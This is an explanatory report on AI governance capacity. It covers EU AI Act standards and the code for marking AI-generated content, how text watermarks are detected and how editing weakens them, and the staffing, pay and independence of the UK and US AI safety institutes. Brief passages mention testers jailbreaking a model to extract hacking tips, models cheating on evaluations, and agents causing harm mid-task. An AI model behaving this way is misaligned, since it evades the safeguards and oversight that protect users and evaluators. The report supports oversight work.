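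Missing standards can also prevent manufacturers from assessing their own products. Some EU product laws let a manufacturer do this, without an outside body, if it follows harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the Omnibus allows this only when the manufacturer has also applied standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for the system itself. These requirements include risk management, data quality and accuracy. EN 18286 covers a duty of the provider, so applying it doesn't meet this condition.

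EN 18286 took just under a year from enquiry to citation. At the same pace, the risk-management standard would gain legal effect in April or May 2027, about seven months before the first duties begin. Firms would have that time to redesign their procedures, or less if the standard were delayed. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says the new dates are fixed regardless of when standards are published. If the standards are late again, the duties will start without them unless legislators change the law a second time.

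### The duty to mark AI-generated content

The EU has used a code of practice to add detail to the AI Act's rules on AI-generated content. Article 50 of the Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can identify it as artificial. Systems that came onto the market from 2 August 2026 had to comply immediately. Older systems had until 2 December, two months earlier than the Commission had proposed, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*.

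*Deployers*, the organisations that use these systems, have a separate duty to disclose when content is a deepfake. They must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. A newspaper can therefore publish an AI-drafted article without a label if an editor has checked it, though the text may still contain the provider's hidden mark.

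Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, describes how independent experts wrote the code in a process that the EU AI Office coordinated. The final version appeared in June 2026, less than two months before the duty began. Several kinds of text now help a firm work out what the law requires, and they differ in legal force:

| Text | Who writes it | What a firm gains by following it |
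|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | Committees of the European standards organisations | A presumption that it complies |
| Code of practice | Independent experts, with the AI Office | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but no presumption |
| Guidelines | The Commission | Knowledge of how the Commission reads the law |
| Implementing act | The Commission, if it finds the marking code inadequate | Compliance with common rules for marking |

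The Commission and the member states' AI Board have recognised the marking code as adequate, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026). Signatories can rely on the code's measures to show that they meet Article 50, while other firms have to show that their own methods do.

The first draft of the code, from December 2025, required several layers of marking for everything. National Law Review's *AI-Generated Content in the European Union* explains that the final version accepts a single layer for systems in closed environments and for free-form text that can't carry metadata. Signatories may also use other techniques if they can prove these are equally robust, reliable, effective and interoperable. Tools that try to recognise AI content without relying on a mark are optional, because the code's drafters considered them too immature. Signatories have until 2 February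 2027 to meet the code's interoperability requirement.

### Signed metadata

*Signed metadata* is a signed statement attached to a file about its origin. When a model generates an image, the provider's software computes a hash of the image, adds details such as the model's name and the date, and signs both with the provider's secret key. A viewer's software checks the signature with the provider's public key and recomputes the hash, which won't match if even one pixel has changed.

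A valid signature is strong evidence, but metadata is easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without the statement, and so does any program that saves only the picture. A missing signature is therefore almost no evidence of whether a person or a machine made the image.

Plain text is harder to mark. A paragraph pasted into an email has no place to store a signature, so the mark has to be in the wording itself.

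### Statistical watermarks

A language model often has several good choices for its next word. A *statistical watermark* tilts these choices in a pattern that readers don't notice but that software can detect. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, an open-source method from Google DeepMind, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026). A simpler method that the United Nations University describes, the "green list", shows the principle:

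1. Before each word, the software uses a secret key and the preceding words to sort the vocabulary into a green half and a red half.
2. It slightly raises the chance that the model will pick a green word.
3. The lists change with every word, so no word is always green and readers see nothing unusual.
4. To check a text, a detector with the key recreates the lists and counts the green words.

A person who knows nothing about the lists will choose green words about half the time. In a text of N words with G green ones, the detector calculates how far the count is from chance:

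z = (G − N/2) ÷ √(N/4)

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green words exceeds the average expected by chance. A standard deviation is the typical size of a chance variation. An unmarked text of 200 words would have 100 green words on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.07. If 140 are green, z = 40 ÷ 7.07 ≈ 5.7. An unmarked text would have at least that many green words about once in 130 million.

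Suppose somebody rewrites half of the text. The 100 words that remain include 70 green ones, and about 50 of the 100 new words are green by chance. The total falls to 120, and z falls to 2.8. An unmarked text reaches 120 about once in 350 times, which is too often to justify convicting a student when a university or platform checks millions of texts.

The operator of a detector has to choose how many green words are enough to flag a text. The consequences, assuming texts of 200 words and a model that picks green words 70% of the time, are:

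| Green words needed | Unmarked texts wrongly flagged, per 10 million | Marked texts found, unedited | Marked texts found, half rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | About 28,000 | Over 99% | 53% |
| 130 | About 130 | 95% | 8% |
| 140 | Fewer than 1 | 53% | 0.2% |

No setting works well for short texts that people have edited heavily. At a setting of 120, the detector misses almost half of them and wrongly flags thousands of unmarked texts. If only 1% of 10 million texts were marked, and people had rewritten half of each marked text, about a third of the flagged texts would be false positives. At 140, the detector produces almost no false positives, but it misses nearly all the edited texts and almost half of the unedited ones.

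Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts. If half of an 800-word text is rewritten and 60% of all its words are still green, z is back to 5.7. A platform could therefore set a strict threshold for z and decline to judge short texts.

Critics of the EU rules argue that a watermark must make writing worse because it influences word choice. Kalina Bontcheva, a professor of text analytics who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replies that quality suffers only in very short texts. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the drafters discussed a threshold with the major providers and set it at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. To reach a z of 5.7, a model would have to choose green words 90% of the time in a 50-word text, which would leave it little freedom, but only 70% of the time in a 200-word text. Text with few alternatives, such as a quotation or a list of dates,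 is hard to mark at any length.

### What a mark proves

A genuine watermark can still mislead readers about who wrote a text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a press release written by a person could end up marked if a company uses Claude only to tidy, translate or format it. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes the mark as a way to estimate how likely it is that Claude was involved in writing a text. A teacher or employer could easily mistake that estimate for a finding that Claude wrote it.

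Checking for several companies' watermarks increases the number of false positives. Other signatories of the code will have their own watermarks, so a platform might run ten detectors on each text. If each wrongly flagged 130 unmarked texts in 10 million, together they would flag up to 1,300.

The lack of a mark is even weaker evidence that a person wrote the text. The author may have rewritten a model's answer or used a model released before the marking duty applied. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can also switch off the watermarking.

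Enforcement depends heavily on how well marks survive ordinary editing. According to the United Nations University, Anthropic claims that its text mark can survive some copying and light editing. A regulator couldn't pass or fail a product on that claim. A usable test would specify the length of the text, the kind and amount of editing, and the acceptable rate of false accusations, then require the detector to find a minimum share of the marked texts. In the example above, a provider could truthfully report that it found 53% or 0.2% of half-rewritten texts, depending on where it set the limit. The test would also need to cover translation and paraphrasing by another model, which are as easy for most people as correcting a few words.

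### Who writes the standards

Critics complain that company engineers dominate the committees that write standards, and so help decide what the law requires of their employers. Even an engineer acting in good faith will naturally find the way they built a product reasonable, and may resist a test that the product would fail.

The usual reply is that few other people have the knowledge or the time. A member who gave half a day a week for two years would spend 52 working days on one standard. A large company can easily spare an engineer for that long, but a consumer group with a few staff can't, and a university researcher may get little professional credit for the work. As for knowledge, the providers who discussed the 200-token threshold had probably tested watermarks on their own models more thoroughly than anyone else. But they had an interest in where it was set, because a higher threshold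 would presumably have let them leave more text unmarked.

Outsiders can take part in standards work. Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes its members as coming from industry, society and academia. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, though this doesn't show how much influence ANEC had.

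On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in how AI standards are made (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). If the committees published who attended and who proposed each change, outsiders could see whether companies had weakened a requirement. Openness would not give consumer groups more engineers. Public funding for independent experts would do more to address that shortage, as would independent tests of the numbers in a draft. For example, SynthID-Text is open source, so a university laboratory could measure for itself how quality and detection change at 100, 200 and 400 tokens, rather than rely on a provider's claims.

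The Commission can also refuse to cite a standard that is too weak. For EN 18286, it had about three months to do so between the standard's adoption and its citation. But this power is hard to use when standards arrive late. If the Commission rejected the risk-management standard in spring 2027, firms would probably reach the December deadline without one. The Commission would therefore be under pressure to accept a mediocre standard.

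## Who does the work

Consumer groups that want a say in AI standards are short of engineers, and so are some of the public bodies that apply AI rules. One estimate from 2022 put technical governance work on large-scale AI risks at the equivalent of roughly 8 to 15 full-time staff. There seems to be no current count, but British figures give an idea of how much the field has grown. AISI's forerunner, the Frontier AI Taskforce, had 14 researchers in 2023, according to the ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. AISI now has more than 100 technical staff.

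### The occupations

| Task | Occupation | Typical employers |
|---|---|---|
| Making a chip sign, meter or help locate itself | Hardware security and firmware engineers | Chip companies, think tanks |
| Timing chips' replies, tapping data-centre traffic | Network engineers | Cloud companies, chip companies, think tanks |
| Checking export records and inspecting sites | Export-control analysts, hardware specialists | BIS, exporters, private auditors |
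| Building harnesses and eliciting abilities | Machine-learning engineers | AISI, CAISI, non-profits such as METR, AI developers |
| Attacking simulated networks and testing sandboxes | Offensive security specialists | Evaluation institutes, contractors such as Irregular, AI developers |
| Choosing how many runs or chips to check | Statisticians, measurement scientists | NIST, evaluation institutes, auditors |
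| Protecting model weights | Security engineers | AI developers, cloud companies |
| Writing tests and limits into standards | Standards specialists | NIST, national standards bodies, companies |

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 34 new posts for CAISI, 29 of them technical. The posts include 14 for research scientists, research engineers and evaluation scientists, two for senior specialists in cyber offence, and one for a standards architect.

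Many jobs need less technical depth than applicants expect. 80,000 Hours reports that people with a bachelor's degree in computer science often find their knowledge highly valued in Washington, where officials need someone to explain what a compute threshold means in practice. Some of these jobs involve more writing and talking than building.

### Budgets and pay

AISI receives £66 million (about $88 million) a year. CAISI, which the US government has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the total at about $15 million by including half of a two-year loan. AISI also has more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer's *Making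 CAISI the AI agency we need*.

The Trump administration has asked Congress for $27 million for CAISI in fiscal 2027. (Gates and Szakal (2026) give $28 million in *NIST Budget Update*.) No other NIST programme would get an increase, and the request would cut NIST's total budget by more than half, mostly by dropping projects that Congress had added. Only about a third of CAISI's extra $16 million is for salaries and benefits, and much of the rest is for research contracts, outside services and equipment. With the increase, NIST expects to publish eight reports on rapid tests of advanced models in 2027, instead of four.

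The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year to do a basic version of its job and $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it. The institute assumes that each employee costs about $350,000, including overheads. After allowances for contracts and computing, $84 million would pay for roughly 185 people.

CAISI would also have to recruit them. In fiscal 2025, NIST's AI programme as a whole committed only $38 million of the $51 million it received, and had the equivalent of 67 full-time staff for 81 posts, perhaps partly because hiring was slow. NIST expects the 34 new posts to take time to fill, so its request counts them as the equivalent of only 25 full-time staff in their first year.

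BIS has a much larger budget because it administers export controls on many products besides AI chips. The administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027. Avellar and Grunewald say BIS's budget is still small for the job and its technology is outdated, and they don't expect the requested sum to be enough.

Pay for technical staff is similar at the two evaluation institutes:

| Post | Annual pay | In US dollars |
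|---|---|---|
| AISI, level 5 | £105,000–115,000 | About $141,000–155,000 |
| AISI, level 6 | £125,000–135,000 | About $168,000–182,000 |
| AISI, level 7 | £145,000 | About $195,000 |
| CAISI, lower technical grade in the budget request | $143,913 | $143,913 |
| CAISI, higher technical grade in the budget request | $169,279 | $169,279 |
| Top of the ordinary US federal scale in Washington, 2025 | $195,200 | $195,200 |

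The AISI figures come from JobLeads' *Research Engineer- Control Team*, a copy of a 2025 job advertisement. AI companies pay far more. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), many of AISI's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages from them. Even a $2 million package would be about ten times AISI's top pay rate below senior leadership.

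### How governments recruit

Britain recruits engineers mainly through a special pay scale. At AISI's level 7, a "technical talent allowance" adds £76,230 to a base salary of £68,770. This lets AISI pay engineers more than the civil service usually would without raising salaries elsewhere. AISI has recruited a large technical team this way, but pay is unlikely to be the only reason, since the same people could earn much more at an AI developer. AISI also offers early access to advanced models, priority use of public supercomputers, and work that some staff describe as a government "tour of duty".

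Higher pay doesn't remove every obstacle. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes rigid promotion rules that frustrate staff, and security checks that can stop experts who haven't lived in Britain for long from sharing what they know in classified settings. AISI tells applicants that ordinary security clearance usually requires at least two years of recent UK residence, and the highest level usually ten. An expert who moved to London this year might therefore be able to test a model but not discuss the most sensitive results with the intelligence agencies. CAISI is stricter about nationality. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* says all CAISI employees must be US citizens, which rules out many researchers at American companies and universities.

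US agencies can also borrow people. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows temporary assignments from outside the federal government, and one agency can lend staff to another without charging for them. Other agencies can pay CAISI to run evaluations. The Institute for Progress considers these methods too piecemeal to support even the basic version of CAISI. A loan between agencies is temporary and doesn't increase the government's total staff.

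Fellowships and research visits bring in people who don't want a permanent government job. CAISI's Applied Systems team recruits researchers through a National Academies programme with two application rounds a year, and NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also invites guest researchers. 80,000 Hours calls fellowships and internships one of the best ways into policy work, which may be good advice for applicants but doesn't show how much the host agency benefits from a fellow who leaves after a year.

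Contractors can supply a whole team at once, but their clients still need staff who can check the work, as the incidents in Irregular's tests showed. AISI also funds outside researchers, with more than £15 million in grants.

Accredited private auditors might add the most staff for export controls. Avellar and Grunewald want auditors to examine shipping records, inspect data centres and check that sellers have investigated their customers. BIS would decide who was qualified and follow up on suspicious findings. No such accreditation system exists yet, so nobody knows how many violations it would catch. If exporters chose and paid their own auditors, lenient auditors might win more business, so BIS would need to repeat some of the audits itself.

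### Turnover at CAISI

CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer reports that the administration's dislike of Anthropic was part of the reason. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The head of NIST has been acting director since. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) mentions other departures but doesn't say how many.

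In October, the White House planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials into its own offices, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Losing three people would matter at an institute this small, even if they kept working on the same subject. The instability may also discourage applicants, who would give up a much higher salary for a post that might change within months.

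AISI has changed directors too. Adam Beaumont, a former GCHQ official, was interim director in May, and Henry de Zoete had replaced him by September.

### Staff from the companies they test

Many of the people who know how to test an advanced model have worked for a company that builds one. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and two of the institute's research leaders have between them run teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such people know where to look for weaknesses, but they may also have friends at their former employer, own shares in it or hope to work there again.

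AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining AISI. The New York Times reports that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion. At that valuation, a $10,000 stake from early 2023 would be worth more than $2 million, before dilution from new shares. Nobody with that much money at stake should judge Anthropic's models, so a rule that staff must sell their shares is easy to justify.

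Someone who has sold their shares in an AI company could still soften a report to protect a future job there. Tours of duty make this more likely, since everyone expects to leave. Outside evaluators embedded in AI companies could face the same temptation. A government could ban departing staff, for a year or two, from joining any company they had tested, but fewer people would then apply.

The limited evidence from AISI suggests that its staff are not lenient with former employers. AISI says it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's and Google's. Its testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of the newest version of ChatGPT. But AISI keeps much of its research private, so outsiders can't tell whether it has withheld embarrassing findings.

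A strict ban on anyone who has worked at a developer would exclude some researchers whom others in the field respect. Burns's removal shows that officials can reject such a researcher because of a past employer. It seems better to require staff to sell their shares, keep them off tests of their recent employers' models, and publish enough detail for another institute to repeat the work.

### Who controls the tools

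Engineers who build a test can't choose who will use it in five years. A harness that tests whether a model will help with a weapon could also test whether its political answers please the government. NIST's request includes $11 million for rapid tests of models' performance, vulnerabilities and national security threats, and another $5 million for research and published evaluations "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values".

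A government can also misuse an accurate test by choosing which results to release. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) asked two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on advanced models. CAISI still published assessments of two Chinese models that summer, so any such order did not stop all publication. By November, the Associated Press reported that publication had stopped. If a government published only its findings about foreign models, it could mislead the public about which models were dangerous even if each report was accurate.

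Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's leaders now report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials will alter or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, says that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and draws attention away from privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

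Supporters of the change expect CAISI to gain influence, and perhaps money, by being closer to the president. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the change. Both sides could be right, because CAISI could have more influence on decisions while telling the public less.

Legislation could protect CAISI from some of this pressure. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* recommends that Congress guard CAISI's mission against political turnover and increase its funding. Open-source tools also help, because anyone can use software such as AISI's Inspect. If a government withheld a test's results, a non-profit could repeat the test, as long as it could get access to the model and write comparable tasks.

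Parliament has had some difficulty overseeing AISI. In a letter to de Zoete, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a meeting request and had then proposed a date when members were unavailable.

### Engineers or authority

80,000 Hours describes people with quantitative backgrounds as "badly undersupplied" in governance and says there are far more jobs than people qualified to fill them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in July that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector.

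CAISI's recent experience suggests that even skilled technical staff can have little influence on policy. Transformer describes CAISI's technical staff as among the best in Washington, and they include Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's new models days before the administration's export controls took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities. But the decision came out of a struggle among the president's advisers, who seem to have given CAISI's findings little weight. No law requires the government or the companies to act on what CAISI finds.

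BIS can refuse a licence or fine an exporter, but it lacks the people and technology to check where many of the chips go. More legal powers would help BIS less than they would help CAISI, because BIS can't fully use the powers it already has.

AISI has no regulatory powers either, but Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety reports on their recent models list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. AISI has more staff and closer links to the rest of government, including a chief technology officer who also advises the prime minister. Even without legal powers, a well-staffed institute can therefore influence companies, at least while those companies cooperate, but it couldn't make one hand over a model or delay a release.

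The lack of openings at the two institutes is another reason to doubt that a shortage of engineers is the immediate problem. At the end of September, none of CAISI's six teams was hiring, and AISI's careers page has recently listed no open technical roles. Engineers could still be in short supply, because CAISI might struggle to fill 185 posts at its current pay if Congress funded them.

A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte would write CAISI into law and provide $20 million a year. A House committee approved it unanimously in June. Obernolte thinks CAISI will need closer to $100 million, but he dropped an amendment that would have provided that much. FedScoop reports that he thought it was too early to know the right figure, while Transformer points to a House rule that capped the amount at $20 million. The bill would make CAISI harder to abolish but would not require companies to follow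 its advice. A broader draft bill would require developers to hire licensed auditors, but not to follow their recommendations.

### AI systems as staff

AI systems can already do some of this work, especially the reading. The Institute for Progress says evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. Evaluators who check only the final result can miss serious mistakes. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted by the Associated Press, gives the example of an agent that books the right flight but does something harmful along the way. AISI already has models read records for signs of cheating, and it has released a tool, Transect, that helps evaluators follow an agent's work, choose what to investigate and check their interpretation against the record.

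Using a model to screen test records saves most of the reading time, but people still have to measure what the model misses. Suppose a test produces 1,000 records and each takes a person an hour to read. One person would need about six months to read them all, but only two and a half weeks to read 100 that a model flagged. If 50 of the 1,000 runs involved cheating and the model flagged 45 of them, the other five would be among the 900 records it didn't flag. A person who read 100 of those 900 at random would have about a 45% chance of finding at least one of the five.

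BIS could save time in a similar way. Avellar and Grunewald propose an online platform where exporters would upload licences, invoices and shipping records, and a language model would check that the names, quantities and destinations agreed. This would suit an agency with few staff and many documents. It would not catch a smuggler whose forged documents agreed with one another, so BIS would still need inspectors.

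Developers use AI more ambitiously, to speed up their own research. The faster progress that METR found at Anthropic was on well-specified tasks. Some governance engineering is well specified too, such as writing software to compare a chip's signed report with a list of approved versions. Deciding which threat to test, or how much evidence should delay a release, is much less well specified.

The institutes might not catch up with the companies even if AI made public engineers twice as productive. GovInsider reports that staffing and investment in AI safety at public institutions are growing more slowly than private AI research. If the companies use the same models, they will also work faster, and the institutes will have more new systems to test.

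An institute that relies on a developer's model also has to decide how far to trust it. Models from the same company may share weaknesses, so one may overlook flaws in another. The institute could use a competitor's model for the review, or an open one that it runs itself, and have people check a sample of the results. Measurements of human performance, such as how long an expert takes to attack a network, will still need people.
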